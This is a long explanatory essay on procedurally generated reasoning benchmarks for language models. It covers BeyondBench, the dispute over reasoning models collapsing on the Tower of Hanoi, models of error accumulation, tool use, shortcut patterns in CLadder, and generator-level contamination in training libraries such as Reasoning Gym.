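3. It draws 5 and subtracts it from the 30, which gives 25.

Sentence patterns then turn the graph into text, such as "A crate holds 6 red apples and 4 green ones. A shop buys 3 crates and throws away 5 bruised apples. How many apples are left?" The generator already has the answer, 25. To make the problem harder, it can add another operation at the end, give an operation more inputs, or shuffle the facts so that the solver must work out which calculation comes first.

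An arithmetic graph has exactly one answer, but a puzzle can have several or none. A Sudoku grid with too few filled cells has many solutions, and a scorer that stores only one of them will mark the others wrong. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) point out that DyVal and several later generators don't check for this.

### How BeyondBench makes and checks its items

BeyondBench, presented at ICLR 2026, has 44 tasks in three suites. The easy suite has 29 tasks, such as adding or sorting a list of numbers. The medium suite has five kinds of number sequence, in 49 variations. The hard suite has ten kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, logic grids and the Tower of Hanoi, in 68 variations. The benchmark's total of 117 variations counts only the medium and hard suites.

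Srivastava and colleagues describe the hard suite as NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast method that solves every case. That description is wrong for some tasks. The Tower of Hanoi has a short, well-known procedure, and they use a fast exact method to check the answers to another task, which is to find the order of multiplying matrices that takes the fewest operations.

For the simpler tasks, a program computes the answer directly. For the puzzles, it runs a constraint solver, which tries values systematically and backs up whenever one breaks a rule. The solver keeps going until it has found every solution. The generator skips puzzles with no solution, and a model gets credit for any solution the solver found. For example, BeyondBench accepts both ways of placing four queens on a 4×4 chessboard so that none attacks another.

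Each BeyondBench task is supposed to have more than 10¹⁵ possible items. If a training set contained 10¹² examples, the chance that a new item exactly matched one of them would be below one in a thousand (10¹²/10¹⁵). But many of these items differ only superficially. Renaming a peg in the Tower of Hanoi, for example, does little to make a problem new. Srivastava and colleagues count over 10¹⁸ Tower of Hanoi problems, using 3 to 12 disks, random starting positions and letters as peg names. Twelve disks have 3¹² = 531,441 legal positions, and there are 15,600 ways to name three pegs with different letters. That makes about 8 billion combinations, so most of the 10¹⁸ must come from other choices.

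Srivastava and colleagues accept that their guarantee covers only exact copies, and they count learning a general method from similar problems as genuine learning. They fine-tuned five models on 66,000 BeyondBench items and tested them on items generated from a different seed. Scores rose by 27–38% on the easy and medium suites and by 10–15% on the hard suite, so training on the generator's output helps even when the test items are new.

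The benchmark also estimates how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) each solution needs. If a solution would take up more than 85% of a model's output limit, the generator cuts the puzzle's size by a fifth and tries again. This avoids puzzles whose solutions are too long for the model to output, although a model with a low limit may then get smaller puzzles than other models.

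### Scores with and without tools

Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models. GPT-5 had the highest average across the three suites, 83.6%, scoring 97.3% on the easy suite and 71.7% on the hard one. The best open model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 76.0% and scored 59.4% on the hard suite. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B averaged 49.5% and scored 27.2% on the hard suite.

GPT-5 had tools for those scores, including one that runs code. The researchers also tested four models with the tools switched off.

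| Model | Average, no tools | Average, all tools | Hard suite, no tools | Hard suite, code only | Hard suite, all tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 83.6% | 50.3% | 67.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.8% | 81.7% | 41.4% | 62.8% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1% | 82.0% | 22.3% | 48.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.1% | 74.3% | 42.1% | 56.4% | 61.2% |

Tools cut GPT-5-nano's gap to GPT-5 from almost 29 points to less than two, and put it slightly ahead of GPT-5-mini. Running code accounts for only part of this change. On the hard suite, code alone narrows the gap to GPT-5 from 28 points to 18.5, while all the tools together narrow it to less than two.

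Tools also affect the ranking, and the leaderboard's note mentions them only for the GPT-5 family. If GPT-OSS-120B ran without tools, its 76.0% should be compared with GPT-5's tool-free score of 66.8%, which would put the open model ahead. Srivastava and colleagues interpret GPT-5's lead as a sign that proprietary models have advantages beyond scale, possibly including internal tool use.

BeyondBench also reports that models scoring above 90% on benchmarks such as GSM8K get only about 50% on "equivalent" generated tasks, and concludes that older benchmarks overstate reasoning ability. But its chart compares those benchmarks with the hard suite, and a Sudoku is not equivalent to an arithmetic word problem. A lower score on a different and harder task is weak evidence of contamination. GSM-Symbolic made a closer comparison by keeping the type of problem the same.

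The results also suggest a scoring problem. BeyondBench reports how often its program could read each model's response. On the medium suite, this figure is exactly 92.00% for most of the models listed, from one with 0.5 billion parameters to GPT-5. Such different models are unlikely to make formatting mistakes at the same rate, so the cause is probably in the items or the program that reads the answers. If unreadable responses count as wrong, no model can score above 92% on that suite.

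Published BeyondBench scores have not kept up with new models. The software's download page, PyPI's *BeyondBench*, describes an April 2026 release with 79 tasks, but the top five models it lists are still GPT-5, its two smaller versions, o3 and o4-mini.

### The collapse in *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known dispute over adjustable difficulty began in June 2025 with a paper from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that they could make larger step by step:

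- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
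- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models had to list every move, and a simulator carried out the moves and checked each one against the rules. The researchers took 25 responses from each model at each size, mostly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models, with a limit of 64,000 tokens.

On small puzzles, the ordinary versions of these models matched or beat the reasoning versions and wrote less. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, and neither version solved any large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. The models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached sizes they couldn't solve, though they were well below their output limit. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution procedure in the prompt, the models failed at about the same size. The researchers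 concluded that these models don't develop general problem-solving abilities beyond a certain level of complexity.

### Items that no model could pass

Some of the river-crossing puzzles in Apple's study had no solution, and the study counted every response to them as a failure. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, that six or more pairs cannot cross the river in a boat that holds three.

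The simulator could not detect this mistake because it only tested whether a proposed solution was legal. Finding out whether a solution exists requires a search. With six pairs, each of the twelve people and the boat can be on either bank, so there are at most 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements, which a program can check almost instantly. BeyondBench's solver does this kind of check before a model receives the puzzle.

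Shojaee and colleagues removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs from a revised version of their paper. They argue that their finding still holds because most models already fail with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. That defence is reasonable, but it makes the difficulty setting harder to interpret, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. The researchers suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models may have seen few of them in training.

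Other items needed answers longer than the token limit allowed. To move a tower of n disks, a solver moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 disks back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, and since one disk takes one move, M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, so twelve disks take about 41,000 tokens and thirteen take about 82,000, over the limit of 64,000. Apple's revised version leaves out towers with more than twelve disks.

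The token limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this, and argues that models often stop early even when they have tokens left. In one replication, a model described the pattern and said it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. A scorer that requires a complete list of moves marks this as a failure, just as it would an illegal move. Early stopping could also explain why the models wrote shorter reasoning for the largest puzzles. However, many responses contained real mistakes. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move in failed eight-disk attempts came at around move 40 out of 255.

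### How small errors add up

Even a solver that rarely makes a mistake will usually fail a long enough puzzle. If each move is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of moving a tower of n disks without a mistake is p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens (approx.) | All correct at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
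| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | below 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | below 0.01% | 2% | 66% |

A solver that gets 99.9% of moves right completes a ten-disk tower about 36% of the time and a twelve-disk tower about 2% of the time. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so the success rate plotted against the number of disks seems to collapse suddenly, even though the solver is just as accurate at each move.

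Because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, counting the disks a model can handle understates improvement. In BeyondBench's analysis of the seven-disk tower, ordinary models typically went wrong at step 23 of 127 and reasoning models at step 89. The reasoning models got almost four times as far, but a run four times as long is only enough for two more disks.

*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports results for small models trained on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to eight disks. On twelve disks, the models got at least 99.75% of tokens right, but how often they completed the whole solution varied between training runs.

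Shojaee and colleagues tested one version of this explanation. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so a long answer gives them many chances to pick a bad one. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk towers with this randomness on, and it still collapsed at eight disks when the researchers turned the randomness off. This shows that random picking was not the main cause of the collapse, but turning it off does not remove any mistakes the model makes in ranking the tokens.

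Constant, independent errors don't fit Apple's results very well either. If the average first mistake comes at move 40, the solver is right on about 97.5% of moves. It should then complete a five-disk tower only 46% of the time, but Claude's accuracy on five disks was nearly perfect. The error rate must rise as the puzzle gets larger.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that the independent-error formula fits poorly, and proposed another. They suggest that a model's attention, the mechanism that picks out the relevant parts of the text, is always slightly off. These small errors build up over a long text, and the model writes a wrong token once their total passes a threshold. Their formula for accuracy is:

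a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here c is the length of the task, r is a noise rate, and q is roughly the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. Γ is the gamma function, and γ is its incomplete version, whose integral stops at the second value in the brackets. For q = 2 the formula reduces to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). If r is 0.0001, accuracy is almost 100% at length 30, 63% at length 100 and 11% at length 300. If errors were independent and accuracy at length 100 were also 63%, it would be 87% at length 30 and 25% at length 300. The new curve stays flat for longer and then falls faster, which is closer to the pattern Apple found.

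The researchers tested this formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, models had to write the first c moves for a ten-disk tower. The disks had scrambled labels, so a memorised solution would not work, and the prompt explained how to find the disk for each move from the move's number in binary. Accuracy fell as c grew, in line with the formula. (The formula failed completely for ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but fitted once the prompt forced the model to use one fixed method.)

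Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the collapse comes from accumulated small errors, not a failure of reasoning, since the model only had to follow instructions. Shojaee and colleagues had concluded the opposite from a similar experiment. In their view, a model that can't carry out a procedure it has been given has a reasoning problem. The two teams mostly agree about what happens, but disagree about whether carrying out a long procedure accurately counts as reasoning. A good fit to a curve with two adjustable constants can't resolve that disagreement, though it makes a sudden loss of ability at eight disks less plausible.

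### When models may write a program

Lawsen asked several models to write a program that prints the 32,767 moves for fifteen disks, instead of listing the moves directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a correct program, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

This shows that the models could state the solution to a far larger puzzle than they could solve by writing out every move, but it is weaker evidence that they worked out that solution themselves. Shojaee and colleagues object that programs for these puzzles are standard and probably in the training data, so a model could recall one. They compare tool use to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration by hand. The teacher already knows the answer and is testing whether the student understands the method.

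A puzzle without a familiar program avoids this objection. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, generated random logical formulas with many terms. Each term is active when three specific variables are all 1, and the formula's output is 1 if an odd number of the terms switched on in that example are active. The model gets the first terms of the formula and 32 new examples, and has to find the next term. When an example's output is 1, the total must be odd, so the new term must be active if two known terms are active and inactive if three are.

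The answer is always three variables, so output length cannot be the problem, but the working gets longer. With 255 known terms, about half are switched on in each example, so a solver that goes through all 32 examples makes about 4,000 small checks, about the number of moves in a twelve-disk tower.

Koplow and colleagues tested two newer models, Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8. With 15 known terms and no tools, Sol got 10 out of 10 right and Opus 6 out of 10. With 127 known terms, each got 3 out of 100. With 255, Sol got 1 out of 100 and Opus none, where guessing would succeed once in 220 attempts. When the models could run code, Sol got 44 out of 46 right at 255 terms and Opus 49 out of 50. (Four more of Sol's attempts ended in server errors, and counting them as failures gives 88%.)

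Another experiment, with two smaller Qwen models, separated writing a program from running it. After a model had solved one step with code, the researchers left the working program in the conversation, switched off execution and asked for the next step. Accuracy fell below 1%, and three chances to revise didn't help. The models had a correct method but couldn't carry it out themselves at that length.

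### What the difficulty setting measures

In the Tower of Hanoi, the number of disks mainly sets how many moves a solver must make without a mistake. Each move follows from a simple rule, so a larger tower needs no new idea. A model may instead fail by stopping early, and scoring only whether the full list of moves is correct doesn't distinguish this from a mistake. Recording the position of the first wrong move is more informative, because it separates an illegal move from an unfinished list. Evaluators can also give the model a correct partial solution and ask only for the next step, as Koplow and colleagues did, so that earlier mistakes don't carry over.

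For other puzzles, the difficulty setting changes how much the solver has to search. Models tested on BeyondBench solved 80–90% of 4×4 Sudoku grids and fewer than 10% of 9×9 grids. But larger puzzles are not always harder. In cryptarithmetic, where letters stand for digits in a sum, GPT-OSS's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that these larger puzzles may offer more structure. Longer words add letters, but they can also add constraints that rule out wrong digits.

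The level at which models fail also rises as they improve. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on puzzles at several levels of difficulty. At the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 failed completely. In a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, only Gemini 3 Pro passed the fourth level and none passed the fifth. A failure at one size therefore applies to the particular models and rules tested, and can't establish a permanent limit.

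None of these studies compared puzzle scores with how well the models do in real work. Developers often let their models run code, and the score with tools is probably more relevant to those uses. The score without tools matters more for long tasks that can't easily be turned into a program, such as keeping track of who agreed to what over a hundred pages of correspondence. Only a test on such documents could show whether a model that loses track of the disks in the Tower of Hanoi also loses track of the agreements.

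## A generator whose patterns could be learned: CLadder

Training on BeyondBench's problems raised scores on new problems from the same generator. The scores alone don't show whether the models became better at solving puzzles or learned regularities in the generator's output. A study from October 2026 looked for such regularities in CLadder, a generator of questions about cause and effect that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023.

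### How CLadder makes a question

CLadder starts from a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to their effects. Each variable has two possible values, such as whether a student drinks coffee. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each item also has a query about the graph, a program that computes the answer, and a template that turns the graph and query into English. Most questions state some probabilities, and the answer is always yes or no.

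The questions come from the three rungs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. *CRAwDAD* (2025), which tested debating models on 10,112 CLadder questions, illustrates the rungs with coffee and test scores. A question on the first rung asks whether students who drink more coffee tend to get higher scores. The second rung is about interventions, such as whether scores would rise if someone made the students drink coffee. The third is about counterfactuals, such as whether a particular student who drank coffee would have scored lower without it.

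Some versions use absurd causes (ear shape affects tar in the lungs), and others replace the variables with invented words ("zory affects gwet"). Both stop a model from relying on what it already knows about coffee or lungs. CLadder found that invented words made almost no difference to scores.

### A question that needs the graph

Causal questions are hard when a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Suppose 1,000 people have an illness, half mildly and half severely, and doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases.

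| | Mild cases that recover | Severe cases that recover | All who recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 90 of 100 | 160 of 400 | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Without the drug | 320 of 400 | 30 of 100 | 350 of 500 (70%) |

The drug raised the recovery rate from 80% to 90% in mild cases and from 30% to 40% in severe ones. But people who took it recovered less often overall, because a larger share of them had severe cases. A simple comparison of the two groups therefore wrongly suggests that the drug does harm.

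To find the drug's effect, a solver works out what would happen if everyone took it, and then if nobody did. The usual notation for this is do(X = x), which means setting X to x by intervention. Here X is treatment, Y is recovery and Z is severity:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

If everyone took the drug, 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 65% would recover. If nobody did, it would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 55%. The drug therefore raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points, although the simple comparison suggests a 20-point drop.

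This calculation is right only if severity influences who gets the drug. Suppose instead that doctors gave the drug at random and it made some people's illness severe. The numbers in the table could be the same, but the simple comparison would be correct, because the extra severe cases would be part of the drug's effect. A solver needs the graph to tell these situations apart. A test with both kinds of question would catch a model that ignores the graph, since it couldn't get both right.

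### Patterns that give the answer away

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that a solver can usually answer many of CLadder's questions about treatment effects by simply comparing two probabilities. These questions give the probability of the outcome without the treatment, then the probability with it, and ask whether the treatment would increase the outcome's chance. The solver only has to see which number is larger and check whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". This rule is nearly perfectly accurate on questions about a treatment's average effect and its effect on the people who received it. It uses only the first two probabilities, although some of these questions contain as many as seven.

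Comparing two probabilities is the correct calculation when nothing influences both the treatment and the outcome. It can also give the right answer by luck in more complicated cases. If a question about the drug began with the recovery rates for mild cases, comparing 80% with 90% would give the right answer, because the drug also helps in severe cases. To make the rule fail more often, a generator would have to give the misleading overall rates, or include treatments that help one group and harm another, so that the answer depends on the size of each group.

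Clarke and colleagues also read the generator's code and found answers that were fixed in advance. One type of question concerns a collider, a variable with two separate causes. For example, talent and good looks might each help an actor become famous. Among famous actors, the two could then appear related even though neither affects the other. The answer to a CLadder question about whether one such cause affects the other is always no, and it is always yes if the question is whether one does *not* affect the other. The question includes a correlation, but the program never uses it to compute the answer.

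CLadder's stories contain another pattern. In the easy version, causes change their effects in consistent directions across all 37 stories that use real words, so a model that recognises the story can often answer without using the numbers. The hard version reverses those directions.

The generator also runs out of different questions for some types. Clarke and colleagues wanted 1,200 of each of its ten types, but for three types it could produce only 960, 432 and 74, so their test set had 9,866 questions. The 41,748 sample questions already published with CLadder may well include some of the same ones for these three types. For the other types, changing the numbers can produce a new question that the same rule solves.

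### What simple models learned from the samples

To find out how far such patterns go, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its only inputs were the question's length, the first, second and last probabilities, which of them was larger, some of their products, and whether phrases such as "increase" or "less likely" appeared. The researchers trained it on nine tenths of the questions, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested it on every question. It answered 86.8% of the questions correctly.

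They also fine-tuned four open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, that probably had little or no prior exposure to CLadder. Before fine-tuning, the models scored between 52.1% and 63.9%, where guessing would give 50%. All four scored over 80% after training on 2,000 of the public sample questions and over 94% after 16,000. The training taught them only to output yes or no, with no reasoning steps. The 3-billion-parameter model improved about as fast as the 32-billion one. The researchers take this as a sign that the models were learning surface patterns, since they would expect larger models to learn causal reasoning faster.

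The table compares the forest with one of the open models before training, OLMo-3.1-32B, and with GPT-5.5, with and without written reasoning.

| What the question asks | Random forest | OLMo, untrained | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8% | 97.3% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Effect on those who received it | 99.0% | 47.5% | 81.6% | 88.6% |
| Overall chance of an outcome | 93.8% | 54.5% | 82.8% | 98.9% |
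| Correlation between two variables | 90.4% | 53.2% | 70.5% | 94.2% |
| How two causes relate once their shared effect is known | 92.2% | 70.1% | 97.4% | 98.3% |
| Whether one cause of a collider affects the other | 100.0% | 50.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| Whether to compare people overall or group by group | 62.2% | 51.4% | 82.4% | 92.4% |
| Effect that bypasses an intermediate step | 81.2% | 70.7% | 80.2% | 89.6% |
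| Effect through an intermediate step | 81.5% | 60.2% | 79.0% | 93.3% |
| What would have happened under fixed rules | 48.6% | 63.2% | 70.1% | 94.0% |
| All questions | 86.8% | 63.9% | 81.4% | 94.7% |

Clarke and colleagues call the forest's accuracy roughly comparable to that of current language models. That is true of models that answer immediately, but GPT-5.5 with reasoning is eight points ahead overall. On questions about what would have happened under fixed rules, the forest is at chance and GPT-5.5 with reasoning gets 94%, so the forest's features can't explain GPT-5.5's success. OLMo also scored 97.3% on average treatment effects before any training on CLadder, which suggests that a model doesn't need to have seen CLadder to compare the two numbers.

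### Why an earlier search found little

In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) had already looked for shortcuts in 19 benchmarks, including CLadder. They trained simple classifiers to predict the right answer from the single words and word pairs in a question, or from measures of readability. Researchers call success through such cues the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it.

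They measured success with Cohen's κ, which adjusts accuracy for guessing:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the classifier's accuracy and P_e is the accuracy expected by chance. Clarke and colleagues treated κ values above 0.2 as a detectable pattern. On a yes/no test with equal numbers of each answer, a κ of 0.2 means 60% accuracy. Nine of the 19 benchmarks exceeded that threshold, and they describe CLadder as among the least open to shortcuts.

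The random forest's 86.8% would be a κ of about 0.74 on the same scale. The two results are compatible because the classifiers used different features. The earlier ones added up evidence from separate words, so they could detect that a question contained "80%" and "90%" but not that the first number was smaller than the second. The forest had that comparison as an input. A search for shortcuts can only find patterns that its features can represent, so a low κ from word counts doesn't rule out a simple numerical rule.

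### Removing information that a solver needs

To test whether language models use patterns in the items, Clarke and colleagues removed parts of the questions and measured how accuracy changed. When they removed the causal graph, the background conditions or both, the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. They then deleted the first probability, the second, or all of them, which should have made the answers impossible to calculate, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

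The researchers conclude that the models are unlikely to be doing formal causal reasoning. The first result is bad for CLadder as a test, because a question that models can answer without the graph doesn't test whether they understand it. But it doesn't show that the models ignore the graph when they have it. A statistician who wasn't told that severity affects both treatment and recovery, but saw separate recovery rates for mild and severe cases, would probably guess that severity needed adjusting for, and would usually be right.

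Chance may be too low a baseline for questions with the probabilities removed. The answers to the collider questions, which make up 4.4% of the set, depend only on their wording, so a model that got all of them right and guessed on everything else would score about 52%. In some other questions, the graph shows that one variable can't affect another, and a good causal reasoner would say so without any numbers. Models might also guess from everyday knowledge, because the new test set, unlike the published samples, contained no versions with invented words. Deleting the numbers from questions that use invented words, such as "zory" and "gwet", would be a cleaner test, since everyday knowledge wouldn't help.

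In another experiment, the researchers removed one token at a time from questions about an outcome's overall probability and ran each version 100 times on GPT-5.2. The model answered one question correctly every time, but almost always got it wrong when they removed "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question correctly only 8% of the time, and removing any one of several unimportant tokens raised its accuracy to close to 100%.

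This is strong evidence that the model is unreliable, but it appears to concern answers given without reasoning first. Clarke and colleagues call the model GPT-5.2, the name they use elsewhere for the version without reasoning. That version got 74.9% of this type of question right, compared with 99.1% for the version that reasons first. A person who had to answer instantly might also be inconsistent on sums they could do on paper.

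### Whether commercial models had learned CLadder's patterns

Clarke and colleagues think high scores are most likely due to models having been trained on CLadder questions and learned their patterns. They did not observe this directly, because the developers of closed models don't publish their training data. They point out that CLadder has been public since 2023, that many repositories contain copies, and that more than 20 other evaluations have used its data. Newer models also score higher, but they are better at most things. Clarke and colleagues also cite a report from the creators of another benchmark, CausalARC, that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked for it, which is suggestive but concerns only one model.

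Some researchers openly train on CLadder. For example, *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small Llama model on it. This shows how easily a benchmark becomes training material, but it is not evidence of what GPT-5.5 was trained on.

Several of the study's results don't fit the explanation well. The collider questions have the easiest pattern, and the forest got every one right. A model that had learned CLadder's patterns should do well on them too, but GPT-5.2 with reasoning scored 58.6% and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning scored 69.7%. On questions about the effect of a treatment on those who received it, comparing two numbers answers about 99% correctly, while all three reasoning models scored between 88.3% and 88.6%. Such similar scores suggest that the models might disagree with the stored answers on the same questions, which someone should check by hand.

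GPT-5.5 with reasoning also scored 94.2% on the easy version of the published samples and 94.5% on the hard version, which reverses the stories' usual directions, so it can't have relied mainly on recognising the story. Writing out its reasoning raised its score by 13 points, and it is not obvious why that would happen if it were recalling patterns. It may have been calculating the answers, at least for some types of question.

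The study gives good reason not to treat a high CLadder score as proof of causal reasoning, because a much simpler method can achieve one. Its evidence that commercial models use that method is weaker.

### The comparison with CounterBench

A model that can reason about causes should also do well on other causal tests. Clarke and colleagues tested this with CounterBench, another group's benchmark of counterfactual questions, which are phrased similarly to CLadder's but use abstract variable names. They used 1,200 of its questions and asked for one-word answers. OpenAI's models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where chance is 50%. The two newest, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 29 to 44 points higher on CLadder, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering.

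But the random forest, which was trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1% on CounterBench. The open models also improved after fine-tuning on 4,000 CLadder questions, from about 50% to between 59.2% and 71.5%. So CLadder's surface patterns carry over to CounterBench, which makes CounterBench a poor test of whether a model can reason without them. This also counts against the idea that the commercial models had learned those patterns, since they should then have beaten chance as the forest did. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the commercial models don't seem to rely on the same combination of features as the forest or the fine-tuned models. They could still be using other patterns that work only on CLadder.

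The scores may also reflect a fault in CounterBench or in how the researchers ran it. On 1,200 yes/no questions, guessing gives a standard error of about 1.4 points, and every untrained model was within about 2 points of 50%. It would be surprising if GPT-3.5-turbo and a 2026 reasoning model were equally bad at this. The stored answers can't be random, since the forest predicted most of them. Perhaps the models gave the same answer to almost every question, which would produce a score of about 50% if half the answers are yes. Counting their yes and no answers would show whether they did. Having people trained in causal inference attempt the questions would also help, since the benchmark might use terms or conventions that a careful solver interprets differently.

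It is also odd that the forest did so well on CounterBench's counterfactual questions after scoring no better than chance on CLadder's counterfactuals with fixed rules. Until someone explains both results, CounterBench scores can't establish how well language models reason about causes.

### Why new items from a public generator don't help

If a test's generator is public, a model can gain an unfair advantage by training on other questions from it, a problem that could be called generator-level contamination. A developer might remove every test question from the training data and still leave in thousands that follow the same rules.

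A training set might contain a question about whether a vaccine increases the chance of an outcome, with the probabilities 23% and 41%. An evaluator who picks a new seed might then get a similar question about exercise, with the probabilities 37% and 52%. No filter would identify these as copies, but a model that has learned to compare the first two numbers can answer both. BeyondBench's vast number of possible items does not protect against this, because the items can share a small number of rules.

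Publishing samples can be as risky as publishing the code. The open models in the CLadder experiment never had access to the generator, but 2,000 questions with answers were enough to raise even the weakest of them above 80%. Researchers publish samples so that others can check the items and repeat the experiment. Once samples are public, though, a high score on the generator's items no longer shows by itself that a model has worked out an unfamiliar kind of problem.

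### Generators built for training

Developers now deliberately train models on generated problems. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) introduces a library of more than 100 generators, covering subjects from algebra to games. Each generator comes with a program that checks answers, so the library is suitable for reinforcement learning. A developer can make the problems harder as the model improves, for example by adding points to a graph or letters to a word.

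CLadder shows that two different problems can have the same shortcut. A reward for the correct answer doesn't distinguish a model that used the shortcut from one that worked through the problem. Stojanovski and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that the library eliminates concerns about memorisation because no two of its problems are identical.

They also tested whether the learning carried over to other tasks. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters trained on the library's algorithmic tasks improved from 23.8% to 52.9% on its algebra tasks, which it had not practised. A gain between such different tasks is unlikely to come from a shortcut in one generator, though the library's tasks may share conventions. In another test, they trained two small models on the library's algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks and tested them on older benchmarks. The Qwen model rose from 48.5% to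 58.2% on MATH but only from 76.2% to 76.7% on GSM8K, and a Llama model gained 1.1 points on MATH and 0.5 on GSM8K. Only Qwen's gain on MATH is clearly larger than statistical noise. Some of that gain might come from learning to format answers, since the training rewarded correct formatting and the MATH test gave the model no worked examples. Still, MATH's problems don't come from the library's generators, so this gain is better evidence of a general skill than a higher score on the library's own tasks would be.

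NVIDIA reports in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) that it used Reasoning Gym as one of the sources for that model's reinforcement learning, which covered 21 environments. *RLVE* (2025) describes a larger collection of 400 environments built to teach reasoning. One of its examples is sorting a list. A program could do this faster and more reliably, but the aim is for the model to learn the steps.

The same libraries are still available as tests. In *Multilingual Reasoning Gym*, Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) translated 94 of the tasks into 13 other languages for both training and evaluation. This is convenient for developers but makes models difficult to compare. If NVIDIA's model beat a rival on Reasoning Gym, it might have done so because it had been trained on those generators and the rival hadn't.

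DiscoGen generates tasks in which an AI agent has to invent machine-learning algorithms, and it is designed to keep training and testing apart. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) set aside a small fixed group of tasks for evaluation and ask developers not to optimise for them. Within each task, the agent experiments on some datasets, and the generator creates the final test on different ones only after the agent has finished, so the agent can't tune its algorithm to them. However, the evaluation tasks are public and come from the same generator, and Goldie and colleagues accept that they could leak into training data. They also tuned agents' prompts on some areas of machine learning and tested the agents on others. Prompts tuned on a wider range of tasks did better in the areas left out. Leaving out an entire area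 is a stronger test than choosing a new seed, because fewer of the generator's patterns carry over.

### Better generators, secret generators and simple baselines

Clarke and colleagues suggest that an ideal generator would be so faithful to its subject that any pattern in its questions would also hold in the real world, making the pattern useful to learn. They think this is unlikely unless real systems supply the data. CLadder could at least become more demanding if it added questions like the one about the drug, in which the same numbers lead to opposite answers under different graphs, and varied the answers to the collider questions. But they doubt that fixing obvious flaws would be enough, since many of the patterns are hard to spot.

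Evaluators could also keep both the generator and its samples secret, as organisers of a competition for causal inference methods have done with some success. Secrecy makes patterns harder to learn in training, but it doesn't make the questions require causal reasoning. It also prevents outsiders from inspecting the generator. Clarke and colleagues discovered the fixed collider answers by reading CLadder's code, and if that code had been secret, people would have been less likely to notice the flaw.

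The easiest proposal is to train a simple model on the public samples and report its score next to those of the language models. On CLadder, this would raise the baseline from 50% to 87%. The baseline is most useful when evaluators report it for each type of question. A language model's score of 95% on collider questions means little when a forest gets 100%, but a score of 94% on counterfactuals with fixed rules is more interesting because the forest is at chance. Evaluators could also give every language model the same practice before testing it.

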